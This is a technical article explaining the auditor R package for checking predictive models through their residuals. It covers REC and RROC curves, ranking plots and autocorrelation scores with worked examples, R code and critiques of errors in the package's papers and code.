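# The auditor R package: checking predictive models through their residuals

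## What auditor does and how it builds on DALEX

auditor is a package for R, a programming language for statistics, that helps people check predictive models by studying the models' mistakes. It works with any model that returns a number, such as a price or the probability of an event. Alicja Gosiewska and Przemysław Biecek, of the Warsaw research group MI².AI, created it. Gosiewska and Biecek (2018), in *auditor*, a preprint that they revised in 2020, gave the first and longer description, and Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *auditor*, an article in The R Journal, gave a shorter one. By "audit" they mean a broad check of a model's performance, its errors and its unusual observations. A legal or organisational review is a different thing. For its input auditor relies on DALEX, another package from the same group, which bundles a model and its data into a standard form.

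### Residuals, and why a single number can hide them

A residual is the observed value minus the predicted value, r = y − ŷ. If a flat sells for 3,500 euros per square metre and a model predicted 3,400, the residual is +100. The residual is positive when the model predicts too low and negative when it predicts too high. The table gives the residuals of two imaginary models for four flats.

| Observed price | Model A predicts | Residual of A | Model B predicts | Residual of B |
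|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,900 | +100 | 2,900 | +100 |
| 3,200 | 3,300 | −100 | 3,100 | +100 |
| 3,500 | 3,400 | +100 | 3,400 | +100 |
| 4,000 | 4,100 | −100 | 3,900 | +100 |

The mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the residuals with their signs ignored, is 100 for both models. So is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared residual. But model B's predictions are all too low by 100, so adding 100 to each would make them all correct, while no constant added to model A's predictions would improve them.

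The statistician Francis Anscombe built the standard example of this problem in 1973. His four data sets have almost the same means, variances and correlations, so the straight line fitted to each is close to y = 3 + 0.5x. In the first set, the points scatter loosely around the line. The second set follows a smooth curve, which leaves negative residuals at both ends of the line and positive ones in the middle. In the third, ten of the eleven points lie on a different line, and the other point has pulled the fitted line away from them. In the fourth, ten points share one x value, so the eleventh alone determines the slope and has a residual of zero. Gosiewska and Biecek conclude that no measure of performance reflects every aspect of a model, and that plots should accompany the numbers.

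DALEX includes a more modern version of the example, the artificial `apartments` data. Biecek, Maksymiuk and Baniecki write in the package's help pages, *moDel Agnostic Language for Exploration and eXplanation*, that the data mimic Anscombe's effect for complex "black box" models, whose inner workings are hard to read. In the R Journal article, Gosiewska and Biecek predict the price per square metre with a linear regression and with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The two models have almost the same RMSE, but the linear model's residuals fall into two clumps with nothing near zero, while most of the forest's residuals are small and a few are large. Because the data were designed to produce this contrast, the example shows that it can happen but not how often it does.

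Linear regression comes with stated assumptions, such as normally distributed residuals with constant variance, and textbooks teach people to check them. Gosiewska and Biecek also argue that because random forests and neural networks have no such list, people tend to treat them as "assumption-free" and habitually skip the diagnosis. They cite no survey of practice, but the state of the software in 2018 fits their account. They point out in the preprint that R's built-in diagnostic plots covered linear and generalized linear models, and that ggfortify, a package that draws validation plots for many kinds of model, did not support random forests from two popular packages.

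The auditor package extends residual plots from linear regression to every other kind of model, which changes how the plots should be read. Residuals that are far from normal violate an assumption of ordinary linear regression, but a random forest makes no such assumption, so there they only hint that the model may have missed some structure in the data. The preprint likewise notes that unequal variance may indicate a poor fit even when the model doesn't assume equal variance.

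### The three objectives

Gosiewska and Biecek give an audit three objectives:

1. To enrich what is known about a model's performance, beyond one average error.
2. To find outliers, influential observations and other abnormal ones. An outlier lies far from the rest of the data or far from its prediction. An influential observation is one whose removal would noticeably change the fitted model, like the eleventh point in Anscombe's fourth set.
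3. To find other problems through the distribution of the residuals. The preprint names three: bias, where predictions lean to one side; heteroscedasticity, where the variance of the errors changes with the prediction or with an input; and autocorrelation, where residuals that follow each other in some chosen order resemble each other.

The objectives overlap in practice. A density plot of the residuals, for example, serves the third objective but also shows individual observations with very large errors.

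### From model to plot

The code below fits a linear model to the apartment data and audits it on separate test data.

```r
library(DALEX)
library(auditor)

price_lm  <- lm(m2.price ~ ., data = apartments)

price_exp <- DALEX::explain(price_lm,
                            data  = apartments_test[, -1],
                            y     = apartments_test$m2.price,
                            label = "linear")

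price_res <- model_residual(price_exp)
plot_residual(price_res, variable = "surface")
score_mae(price_exp)
```

The DALEX function `explain()` runs the model on the supplied data, subtracts the predictions from the observed values, and returns an object called an explainer. The explainer holds the model, the data, the observed values, the predictions and the residuals. It also holds the functions that compute the predictions and residuals, and a label for plots. Models from different R packages have different internal structures, but explainers present them all in the same format, so auditor can treat a neural network and a linear regression alike.

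`model_residual()` is one of auditor's computational functions, which prepare results for plotting. It copies the residuals, observed values and predictions into a table with one row per observation, then adds each residual divided by the standard deviation of all the residuals. It also appends the input columns, so a plot can arrange the residuals by any input, here the surface area of the flat. *Model Audit* (Gosiewska, Biecek and colleagues), the package's help pages, describes the residuals in this table as sorted, but the code of version 1.3.5 leaves the rows in the order of the data. The user picks an order later through the `variable` argument of a plot function.

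Four more functions compute the data for other plots. `model_performance()` collects scores for a plot that ranks models, `model_evaluation()` handles classification, `model_halfnormal()` compares residuals with simulated ones, and `model_cooksdistance()` measures the influence of each observation. The last works with fewer kinds of models than the others because, outside linear and generalized linear models, it must refit the model repeatedly, which R cannot do for every kind of model.

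*Package auditor*, the introductory page from ModelOriented, the GitHub organisation that hosts the code, lists seventeen types of plot. Fifteen suit both regression and classification, and two suit only classification. The page also gives a shorter pipeline that goes straight from `explain()` to `plot()`. However, the help page for auditor's `plot()` lists methods for the results of the five computational functions and none for an explainer alone, and the introductory page's worked example calls `model_residual()` in between. The longer route is therefore the one to follow for plots. In the preprint's examples, the score functions take the explainer directly, without an intermediate step.

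### What the user must supply

`explain()` requires only the model. If the user leaves out the data, DALEX tries to extract them from the model object. An audit of residuals also needs the observed values, because a residual is the observed value minus the prediction. Biecek and colleagues ask for the data without the target column, so the code above drops the first column of the test set. For a two-class problem, the observed values must be 0 and 1. If the event happened and the model gave it a probability of 0.8, the residual is 0.2.

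Some models also need a custom prediction function. Biecek (2020), in *DALEX v 1.0 and the Explanatory Model Analysis*, predicts the market value of football players with a model fitted to the logarithm of that value. His prediction function converts the output back to euros, and he converts the observed values too. If he had converted only one of them, the residuals would have been meaningless. Converting neither would have given valid residuals in logarithmic units, where a given percentage error produces the same residual for a cheap player as for a star.

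The user can also replace the residual function. One example in the DALEX help pages returns absolute residuals, which discards the signs. With that function, any auditor plot that separates predictions that were too high from those that were too low would be misleading, and a reader couldn't tell why from the plot.

The choice of data matters more than any of these settings. A flexible model can nearly memorise its training data, so its residuals on those data are small whether or not it predicts well elsewhere. Linear regression has a milder version of this problem. If the model includes an intercept, its residuals on the training data always average exactly zero, so they cannot show an overall tendency to predict too high or too low. Using held-out data, which played no part in fitting the model, avoids both problems.

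auditor accepts either kind of data without comment, and its documentation is inconsistent. The R Journal article audits its models on the separate test set. The preprint's long worked example fits three models to 2,000 artificial observations and audits them on the same 2,000, and the introductory page does likewise with a small data set about cars. ModelOriented's *Model residuals audit*, a tutorial that comes with the package, also passes the training data to `explain()`, and the DALEX help page describes the explainer's data field as the data "used for training". A reader who copies these examples will audit how well a model fits, which is easily mistaken for how well it predicts.

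Training data are still the right choice for part of the second objective. An observation is influential because of its effect on the model during training, so it has to be found in the training data. The preprint's example uses those data to find two outliers that Gosiewska and Biecek had planted. Its conclusion that a support vector machine (another flexible type of model) performs best of the three is less well supported, because all three models were evaluated on the data used to train them.

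### The division of labour with DALEX

DALEX mostly helps to show which variables matter to a model's predictions and how a prediction changes as one of them changes. auditor deals with how the predictions fail. This division was clear in 2018. According to the preprint, DALEX then had two simple residual diagnostics: a boxplot of absolute residuals and a curve showing the share of absolute residuals above each size, which is auditor's REC curve flipped vertically.

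Version 1.0 of DALEX, from February 2020, made the division between DALEX and auditor less clear. Biecek arranged the group's methods as a pyramid of increasingly detailed questions about a model, with the diagnosis of residuals in a lower layer, and DALEX gained functions for that layer. `model_diagnostics()` plots residuals, or their absolute values, against the predictions, the observed values or any input, which largely duplicates auditor's basic residual plot. DALEX's `model_performance()` can now draw histograms of residuals, along with ROC and lift curves for classifiers, which auditor also offers.

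Another new DALEX function, `predict_diagnostics()`, checks individual predictions, which auditor does not do. According to RDocumentation's *predict_diagnostics* page, it finds a single case's nearest neighbours in the data (50 by default) and compares their residuals with those of the whole data set. Biecek tried it on Cristiano Ronaldo, whom his model valued at almost 48 million euros. The residuals of similar players spread much more widely than those of players in general, so he advised more suspicion of that prediction. He had fitted the model to the same players, so the true errors for such stars are probably larger still. In the R Journal article, Gosiewska and Biecek had named this kind of local audit as future work for auditor, but it was added to DALEX instead.

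DALEX users no longer need auditor for an ordinary plot of residuals. The auditor package adds more specialised tools, including REC and RROC curves with their scores, checks for autocorrelation and changing variance, measures of influence, and comparisons of several models by how similar their residuals are.

### Why the papers and the package use different names

At first, auditor wrapped models with its own function, `audit()`, which took a model and data, or an existing DALEX explainer, and returned an object of auditor's own class. ModelOriented's *NEWS* (2023), the package's version history, dates the computational functions to version 0.3.0 in August 2018. Version 1.0.0 renamed most functions on 31 August 2019, thirteen days after the date on the R Journal article, so the article was soon out of date.

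| Name in the R Journal article | Current name |
|---|---|
| `audit()` | `DALEX::explain()` |
| `modelResiduals()` | `model_residual()` |
| `modelEvaluation()` | `model_evaluation()` |
| `modelFit()` | `model_halfnormal()` |
| `modelPerformance()` | `model_performance()` |
| `observationInfluence()` | `model_cooksdistance()` |

The revised preprint is a better guide, though it is only partly updated. Its code uses most of the new names but still calls `audit()`, and its chapter on the package's architecture keeps the old list. It also wrongly states that the setting `"_y_hat_"` puts the actual response on the horizontal axis, which could confuse a beginner because that column holds the predictions.

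Much of the old code still runs. `audit()` still works, though it is deprecated. Given a model, it calls `explain()` and returns a DALEX explainer; given an explainer, it returns it unchanged. `modelResiduals()` works with a warning, and since version 1.3.0, from May 2020, `plot()` has accepted some of the old plot names to help readers of the article. The article sets the order of the residuals in `modelResiduals()`, but the current code ignores that setting there, so users must now pass it to the plot function.

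The renaming also created a clash with DALEX, which already had a function called `model_performance()`. The DALEX version reports standard measures such as the mean squared error and R², the share of variance a model explains. The auditor version by default computes MAE, the mean squared error and the areas over the REC and RROC curves, in the form the ranking plot needs. If both packages are loaded, R uses the function from the one loaded last, so writing `auditor::model_performance()` in full, as the preprint does, is safer.

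## Comparing models with REC curves, RROC curves and the ranking plot

auditor has three plots for comparing the overall performance of regression models: the REC curve, the RROC curve and the ranking plot. A very small example is enough to work through all of them by hand. Two new imaginary models, A and B, each make four predictions. The table gives their signed errors, e = ŷ − y, which have the opposite sign to residuals: a positive error means that the model predicted too high.

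| Model | Signed errors | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 2 |

Model A makes a moderate error on every prediction, while model B makes three correct predictions and one large error. They have the same RMSE, but B has a lower MAE.

### REC curves

A Regression Error Characteristic (REC) curve shows what share of a model's predictions fall within each error tolerance. Bi and Bennett (2003), in *Regression Error Characteristic Curves*, introduced it and defined the accuracy at tolerance ε as

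acc(ε) = (number of observations with |ŷ − y| ≤ ε) / n

where n is the number of observations. Their definition also allows squared errors, but auditor uses absolute ones. For the two models the curve is a set of steps:

| Tolerance | acc(ε) for A | acc(ε) for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ ε < 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 ≤ ε < 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| ε ≥ 4 | 1 | 1 |

A higher curve is better, so model B is better at tolerances below 2 and model A is better between 2 and 4. Model A is the better choice for someone who can accept an error of 2 but not an error of 4, even though its MAE is larger.

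If one model's REC curve is never below another's, its error is smaller or equal at every rank, from the best prediction to the worst. Its MAE and mean squared error (MSE) are therefore no larger than the other model's. Bi and Bennett conclude that the REC curves of two models must cross whenever MAE and MSE rank the models differently.

They also draw the curve of a "null model" that always predicts the mean of the training data, which shows how much a real model improves on that prediction. auditor's `plot_rec()` draws curves only for the models passed to it, so a user who wants this baseline has to fit it, for example with `lm(m2.price ~ 1, data = apartments)`, and pass it in with the others.

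### The area over a REC curve

The area between the curve and the line at height 1 summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. For A, this area is a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high, with area 2. For B, it is 4 wide and 0.25 high, with area 1. These areas equal the two MAEs because each observation keeps the curve 1/n lower until the tolerance reaches its absolute error, which adds a strip of height 1/n and width |e|. The strips add up to the mean of the absolute errors.

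Bi and Bennett nevertheless call the area a biased estimate of the expected error, which is the average error over all the cases the model might meet. They argue that the area is too low because it leaves out errors larger than the largest one in the sample. This argument doesn't work for the step curve, because its area is exactly the sample MAE, and on held-out data a sample mean is not systematically too low. On their industrial data, the best model has an area of 0.2209 and an MAE of 0.2215. Errors missing from the sample cannot explain this difference, because both numbers come from the same errors. The area is lower because Bi and Bennett join the points of the curve with sloping lines, which run above the steps and cut off part of the area. If all n errors differ in size, the loss is the largest error divided by 2n, which is negligible in a large sample. With the four observations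 here, the loss is severe, and the areas for A and B fall to 1 and 0.5.

The code behind `score_rec()`, *Area Over the Curve for REC Curves*, departs further from the definition. It takes its points from a helper file, *R/support_function_plot.R*, which adds a zero to the list of errors and divides by n + 1. At each tolerance, the helper counts only the errors strictly smaller than that tolerance, so the curve never reaches 1. `score_rec()` then measures the area between the curve and its highest point, instead of between the curve and 1.

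For model A, whose four errors tie in size, this curve never leaves zero and the score is 0. For model B the score is 1.2. Since lower is better, the function ranks A first, the reverse of the true areas. Ordinary data are much less affected. If all the errors differ in size, the score works out as

(n × MAE − half the sum of the smallest and largest absolute errors) / (n + 1)

With 1,000 observations, an MAE of 100 and absolute errors from 0 to 500, the score is 99.65. It is therefore close to the MAE in a typical regression, but it can be inaccurate in small samples or when many errors tie, as they may when a model predicts whole numbers. `score_mae()` gives the intended quantity without these problems.

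### Why a REC curve cannot show bias

Taking absolute values discards the signs of the errors. A model with errors 2, 2, 2, 2 has the same REC curve as model A, even though it always predicts too high and A's errors average zero.

In both papers, Gosiewska and Biecek take an REC curve with low accuracy near zero error tolerance, followed by a fast rise, as a sign that the predictions are biased. The idea comes from an experiment by Bi and Bennett with 200 artificial observations. They added 1.5 to all the predictions of the true function and got a curve that was flat at first and then climbed quickly. They acknowledge that a model running through the middle of the data, with the observations far away on both sides, would give the same shape, but they call this case rare in practice. The curve shows that few predictions are nearly right. To learn whether the model tends to predict too high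 or too low, the user has to look at the signs of the residuals, and the mean residual is the simplest check.

### RROC curves

The RROC curve keeps the signs of the residuals. Its name and main idea come from the Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) curve, which is used for classifiers. auditor draws ROC curves from the results of `model_evaluation()`. They plot the share of actual positives that a model finds against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a case changes. From the same results, auditor also draws LIFT charts, which compare the positives found with the share of all cases flagged, and precision-recall curves, which show what share of the flagged cases are truly positive as the model finds more of the positives.

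Regression has no threshold to move. Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems*, replaced it with a shift s, a constant added to every prediction. A journal version, *ROC curves for regression*, followed in 2013, and auditor's help pages cite that one. For each shift, the Regression ROC (RROC) curve plots two totals:

OVER(s) = the sum of all e + s that are above zero

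UNDER(s) = the sum of all e + s that are below zero

OVER goes on the horizontal axis and UNDER, which is never positive, on the vertical axis. A model without errors is at (0, 0), in the top left corner.

| Shift | Errors of A | OVER, UNDER for A | Errors of B | OVER, UNDER for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −6, −6, −2, −2 | 0, −16 | −4, −4, −4, 0 | 0, −12 |
| −2 | −4, −4, 0, 0 | 0, −8 | −2, −2, −2, 2 | 2, −6 |
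| 0 | −2, −2, 2, 2 | 4, −4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 8, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 6 | 12, 0 |

A dot marks the model with a shift of zero. The absolute values of the dot's two coordinates add up to n times the MAE, which is 8 for A and 4 for B.

Between the axes, the curves are straight lines, from (0, −8) to (8, 0) for A and from (0, −12) to (4, 0) for B. They are straight because each unit of shift adds one unit to OVER for every prediction that is too high and reduces under-estimation by one unit for every prediction that is too low. The slope changes only when an error changes sign.

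The area over the RROC curve, between the curve and the two axes, is a triangle in both cases. It is 8 × 8 / 2 = 32 for A and 12 × 4 / 2 = 24 for B. Hernández-Orallo proved that the area always equals n²/2 times the variance of the errors. His proof builds up the data one error at a time and finds that each new error adds half of its squared distance to every error already there. The whole area is therefore half the sum of (eᵢ − eⱼ)² over all pairs of observations. That sum equals

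n × Σe² − (Σe)² = n² × (MSE − mean error²) = n² × variance

and halving it gives the result. Model A's errors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, so the area is 8 × 4 = 32. Model B's have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4 − 1 = 3, so the area is 8 × 3 = 24.

Because the area depends only on the distances between errors, a constant bias doesn't change it. Subtracting 1 from all of B's predictions gives errors of −1, −1, −1 and 3, which lowers the MSE from 4 to 3 but keeps the area at 24. In the opening example of four flats, the model that priced every flat 100 euros too low has an area of zero, the best possible score, even though its MAE is 100. The area measures how well a model would perform after the best constant correction, while only the dot shows how it performs without one.

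The area also grows with the square of the sample size, so areas are comparable between models on the same data but not across data sets. Hernández-Orallo suggests dividing both axes by the sample size to remove this effect, but auditor plots the undivided totals.

### When over- and under-prediction cost different amounts

RROC curves are most useful when one direction of error is more expensive than the other. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a retailer whose forecast of next week's sales leaves unsold stock if it is too high and empty shelves if it is too low. He assigns a cost of 2α to each unit of under-estimation and 2(1 − α) to each unit of over-estimation, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5 the total cost is the sum of the absolute errors. At α = 0.8 under-estimation costs four times as much as over-estimation, and at α = 0.2 the reverse is true.

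| α | A as it stands | A with its best shift | B as it stands | B with its best shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 3.2 (shift +2) | 1.6 | 1.6 (no shift) |
| 0.2 | 8 | 3.2 (shift −2) | 6.4 | 4.8 (shift −4) |

Without a shift, model B has the lower cost in both cases. After each model gets its best shift, though, A has the lower cost whenever over-estimation costs more than twice as much as under-estimation. The two curves cross, and the user can't tell from B's smaller area which side of the crossing applies. Users who know the costs should therefore compare models at those costs, and the area should be used only when the costs are unknown or keep changing.

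The MAE can mislead in the same way. In an example of ten observations, Hernández-Orallo compares a model with an MAE of 0.82 and one with an MAE of 1.16. With α = 0.8 and no shifts, the second model has a much lower loss, 6.1 against 10.1, because most of its errors are in the direction that is penalized less.

The slopes of the curve also show that the best shift makes a share α of the predictions too high. With α = 0.8, this means adding a constant so that about 80% of the predictions exceed the observed values. The user must choose this constant before seeing the new outcomes. Hernández-Orallo describes a method that finds the best shift on the training data and applies it to new data, which works well if the two are similar. For a flexible model, a separate validation set is safer, because the model's training errors are too small to determine how far to shift.

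### Errors in the RROC formulas and score

The preprint's formulas for the RROC curve are wrong. Gosiewska and Biecek use the shift to decide which observations count as over- or under-estimated, but add up the unshifted values. They also use residuals where Hernández-Orallo uses signed errors. If we add 3 to each of model A's four predictions, they are too high by 1, 1, 5 and 5, so OVER should be 12. The preprint's formula gives 2 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 0, and UNDER is also 0, so the shifted model would look perfect. Because residuals have the opposite sign to Hernández-Orallo's errors, model B, which only predicts too high, would also appear to predict only too low.

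auditor's help page for the plot, *Regression Receiver Operating Characteristic (RROC)*, includes the shift in the error and uses the correct sign. So does the plotting code, and the curves that users see are correct.

The score is less reliable. `score_rroc()` computes the area over the RROC curve by adding up the pieces between neighbouring points, but it skips the first and last pieces, which correspond to the gap between the two smallest errors and the gap between the two largest. It correctly returns 32 for A, but it returns 0 for B, whose whole area lies in one of the skipped pieces. The omission hardly matters in a large sample without extreme errors. But if one prediction is far worse than all the others, a skipped piece may hold most of the area, and the score will look good even though the error variance is large. Computing the area directly as n²/2 times the variance avoids the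 problem. This formula needs the variance with divisor n, whereas R's `var()` divides by n − 1.

### The ranking plot

The ranking plot is a radar chart that compares models on several scores at once, with a spoke for each score and a coloured outline for each model. To put scores with different units on one scale, Gosiewska and Biecek define a model's inverted score as the best score among the compared models divided by the model's own. The best model on each spoke gets 1, and a model with twice the best error gets 0.5.

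| Score | A | B | Inverted score of A | Inverted score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| MSE | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Area over REC curve | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Area over RROC curve | 32 | 24 | 0.75 | 1 |

Both papers contradict themselves here. They say that models with a larger inverted score are closer to the centre, and in the next sentence that the best model is farthest from it. The second statement is correct, because better models have larger inverted scores, which are plotted farther from the centre.

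The table uses the true areas. Version 1.3.5 computes a best score of 0 on both area spokes for this example, which would make the inverted scores useless because the formula divides zero by zero for the model with that score.

These four default scores form two pairs that largely repeat the same information. The area over the REC curve is nearly the MAE, so leading on both is little more evidence than leading on one. The area over the RROC curve ranks models as the MSE does, unless their mean errors differ. A user who wants a broader comparison has to choose other scores.

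The chart also shows only relative performance. If a third model with an MAE of 0.1 joined A and B, their inverted MAE scores would drop to 0.05 and 0.1 without any change in their predictions. Two very poor models can both reach the rim if they perform equally.

Gosiewska and colleagues state in the help pages that custom scores must be defined so that lower is better. The code inverts every score except the area under the ROC curve, so plain accuracy would put the worst classifier on the outer edge of the ranking plot. For measures like accuracy, the package supplies reversed versions, such as one minus accuracy.

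Beside the radar, a table lists each model's raw scores and the same scores scaled to a reference model. Gosiewska and Biecek define the scaled value as the reference model's score divided by the other model's score, and write that it always lies between 0 and 1. This is wrong whenever another model beats the reference. For example, if the reference model A has an MAE of 2 and B has an MAE of 1, B's scaled MAE is 2 / 1 = 2. The code computes the opposite ratio, which gives 0.5, so a value below 1 in the table that auditor prints means that a model did better than the reference.

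### The two apartment models

The apartment data provide a larger example of the three plots. The training set has 1,000 flats, and R Documentation's *Apartments Data* lists the inputs as surface, number of rooms, district, floor and construction year. The code below adds a random forest to the linear model from the first example and compares the two on the test data.

```r
library(randomForest)

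set.seed(59)
price_rf <- randomForest(m2.price ~ ., data = apartments)
rf_exp   <- DALEX::explain(price_rf,
                           data  = apartments_test[, -1],
                           y     = apartments_test$m2.price,
                           label = "forest")
rf_res   <- model_residual(rf_exp)

plot_rec(price_res, rf_res)
plot_rroc(price_res, rf_res)
plot_radar(auditor::model_performance(price_exp),
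           auditor::model_performance(rf_exp))
```

In the R Journal article, the linear model's REC curve stays low until the tolerance reaches about 130 euros per square metre, then rises steeply. The forest's curve rises steadily from the start but has a tail of large errors. The linear model resembles model A, and the forest resembles model B.

Gosiewska and Biecek conclude from the REC curve that the linear model is biased. More likely, this is the case that Bi and Bennett thought rare, in which the residuals clump on both sides of zero. The linear model's residuals average zero on its training data, and the test data come from the same generating process, so the test residuals should also average close to zero. The two clumps must then lie on opposite sides of zero. Adding a constant to the predictions would not fix this, because the model misses part of the structure of the data.

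SmarterPoland.pl's *DALEX Stories* (2018), a blog post about the same two models, shows that the linear model misses the nonlinear relationship between price and construction year, which the forest captures. A new linear model that combined the strengths of both had a much lower RMSE than either.

On the ranking plot, the forest does better on MAE and REC, and the linear model does better on MSE and RROC. The first two measures reflect absolute errors and the last two reflect squared errors, so the plot shows a single disagreement counted twice. The linear model's lead on MSE must be tiny, because the RMSEs are nearly equal. The RROC plot in the preprint shows that the forest does better for shifts around zero. Since the forest's total area is slightly larger, the linear model must do better at shifts farther from zero, which matter when errors in one direction are much worse than errors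 in the other.

In the preprint, Gosiewska and Biecek also try a custom score, the sum of the fourth powers of the errors, and report that the forest wins on it. This is surprising because fourth powers penalise large errors even more heavily than squares do, and the forest, with its tail of large errors, had already lost on squares. They don't comment on the result.

The blog post advises against using the forest for a different reason. The forest heavily under-predicts the prices of expensive flats, which could cost a seller money. None of the three plots can show this, because the REC curve does not include the signs of the errors, and the RROC curve and the ranking plot combine errors on expensive and cheap flats in the same totals. The pattern appears only when the residuals are plotted against the price.

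## Checking residuals for patterns, outliers and influence

Residuals rise with the observed values, such as flat prices, even when nothing is wrong with the model, so a plot of one against the other should be read with care. Plotting residuals against predictions avoids this problem, but auditor's basic residual plot doesn't do this by default.

### Missed patterns and bias

`plot_residual()` draws a point for each observation, with the residual on the vertical axis. Gosiewska and Biecek write that for an appropriate model the points scatter randomly around zero, whatever the predicted value. A curve suggests the model has missed a pattern, a funnel suggests changing variance, and a point far from the rest may be an outlier. The help pages by Gosiewska and colleagues give `variable = "_y_"` as the default, which puts the observed values on the horizontal axis.

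In *WU #5*, a class worksheet on residual plots, Hardin (2022) explains the problem with plotting residuals against the observed values. Compared with a plot against the fitted values (the model's predictions), each point is shifted sideways by its own residual. Points above zero move right and those below zero move left, so a shapeless cloud ends up sloping upward.

In least squares, the usual method of fitting a linear regression, the size of the slope follows from a short calculation. The residuals on the training data have no correlation with the fitted values, and y = ŷ + r, so

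Cov(r, y) = Cov(r, ŷ) + Var(r) = Var(r)

slope of r on y = Var(r) / Var(y) = 1 − R²

Inferential Thinking's *Numerical Diagnostics* gives the square root of 1 − R² as the standard deviation of the residuals divided by that of the observed values. The slope of the residuals against the observed values is 1 − R², so with R² = 0.8 it is 0.2, even if the model is exactly right. Observed prices include noise, so the highest prices tend to belong to flats whose noise was positive, and no model can predict that noise. *Diagnostic plots* says that a plot of the residuals against the fitted values should be flat if the relationship is linear.

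The package's own tutorial uses the default axis. ModelOriented fits a linear model and a random forest to artificial data on the lifespans of dragons, and concludes that the linear model fits better because the forest's residuals grow along the horizontal axis. The plot against observed values is weak evidence for this, since some slope is normal there. The tutorial also plots the residuals against the predictions, where a slope does indicate a fault. The same test confirms the fault in the apartment forest, whose residuals also rise with its predictions in the preprint. The code for the safer plot is:

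```r
plot_residual(price_res, rf_res, variable = "_y_hat_")
```

`plot_prediction()`, which plots predictions against observed values, has a similar problem. For a least-squares model, a regression line through these points has slope R², so the points tilt away from the diagonal even when the model is correct. The model then seems to predict too high for small observed values and too low for large ones.

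The problem also affects `check_residuals()`, which prints automated checks for outliers, autocorrelation and trend. To test for trend, its code, *Automated tests for model residuals*, fits a smooth curve to the residuals as a function of the observed values and measures how much the curve varies. It then shuffles the residuals 20 times, refits the curve each time, and reports how many standard deviations the real curve's variation lies from that of the shuffled curves. The function prints one warning star for a value above 10, two above 20 and three above 30.

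A correct model can get these stars. For a linear model with R² = 0.8 and 1,000 observations, a rough calculation gives a value of about 18. With 4,000 observations it would be above 30, because the shuffled curves become flatter as the sample grows while the slope of 0.2 stays the same. The check measures only how much the curve varies, so adding 100 to every residual would not change the result. It can therefore miss a model that always predicts too low, although the documentation describes it as "detection of bias".

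Three other plots show the distribution of the residuals without a horizontal variable:

- The density plot shows where the residuals concentrate. A single peak away from zero suggests that the model predicts too high or too low overall, and two peaks suggest that it has missed a difference between groups. The plot can split the residuals by the levels of a categorical variable, or at the median of a numeric one.
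- The box plot shows the quartiles of the absolute residuals, with an extra mark for the RMSE. A mark far above the box means that a few large errors dominate the RMSE.
- The two-sided cumulative plot, which Gosiewska and Biecek introduced, has one curve for negative residuals and another for positive ones. Each curve's final height is the share of residuals with that sign. For the model that priced all four flats 100 euros too low, the positive curve would reach 100% and there would be no negative curve.

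Models can also make similar errors. `plot_pca()` reduces the residuals of several models to two dimensions and draws an arrow for each model. Arrows that lie close together indicate similar residuals. `plot_correlation()` compares fitted values by default, and these usually correlate strongly because every reasonable model approximates the same observed values. In the preprint, this plot shows no serious problem with the apartment models, although both have clear faults. Setting `values = "res"` compares the residuals instead, which is more useful for deciding whether to average two models. If their residuals are uncorrelated and have zero mean and equal variance, averaging the predictions cuts the RMSE by about 29%.

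### Dependence between neighbouring residuals

Checks for autocorrelation depend on the order of the observations. Time series are ordered by time, and autocorrelation means that one error helps to predict the next. In other data, the user can sort the residuals by the predictions or by an input. Autocorrelation then suggests that the model has missed a pattern along that variable.

`plot_autocorrelation()` plots each residual against the next one. In the preprint, the linear model's apartment residuals form four groups on this plot, which Gosiewska and Biecek take as a sign that they are "strongly non-random". But residuals that fall into two clumps will form four groups even in random order, because a residual from either clump can be followed by one from the same clump or the other. `plot_acf()` plots the correlation between residuals one step apart, two steps apart and so on. It indicates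 no serious autocorrelation in the same model, so the four groups are better evidence of the two clumps than of dependence between residuals.

The Durbin-Watson score summarises the relationship between neighbours in one number:

DW = Σ(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)² / Σrᵢ²

The sum in the numerator runs from the second residual to the last. Expanding the square shows that DW is approximately 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring residuals. A value near 2 therefore means no linear dependence between neighbours, a value near 0 means strong positive dependence, and a value near 4 means strong negative dependence.

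The runs score uses only the signs of the residuals. The preprint describes a run as a series of increasing or decreasing values, but the code in *Runs Score* counts each stretch of consecutive residuals with the same sign as a run. It then subtracts the number of runs expected in a random order from this count and divides the result by the standard deviation of the number of runs. The table shows both scores for three positive and three negative residuals in different orders.

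| Residuals in order | Durbin-Watson | Number of runs | Runs score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1 | 0.67 | 2 | −1.83 |
| +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1 | 2.00 | 4 | 0 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 | 3.33 | 6 | +1.83 |

If all of a model's residuals have the same sign, the code returns a missing value for the runs score because it has no second group to count.

Both functions can sort the residuals through their `variable` argument, but by default they keep the order of the rows. The autocorrelation plot sorts by the predictions, so the default plot and the default scores may disagree. ModelOriented's tutorial reports a Durbin-Watson score of 1.95 and a runs score of −1.88 for the dragon forest without choosing an order, so these scores describe only how the dragons are arranged in the file. Sorting by the observed values would be worse, because a correct linear model with R² = 0.8 would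 then have a Durbin-Watson score of about 1.6.

Neither score belongs on the ranking plot, because the plot ranks lower values as better. A model with a Durbin-Watson score of 0.5 would rank above one with the ideal score of 2.

`check_residuals()` also tests for autocorrelation, always in row order. It prints the correlation between neighbouring residuals and adds a dot from 0.1, one star above 0.2, two above 0.3 and three above 0.4. The code compares the signed correlation with these limits, so a correlation of −0.9 gets no mark. The printed number is therefore a more reliable guide than the stars.

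### Changing variance

The scale-location plot shows whether the typical size of the residuals changes. Its vertical axis is the square root of the absolute standardised residual, so an upward trend means the errors grow from left to right. In the preprint, the random forest fitted to the apartment data shows such a trend and the linear model doesn't.

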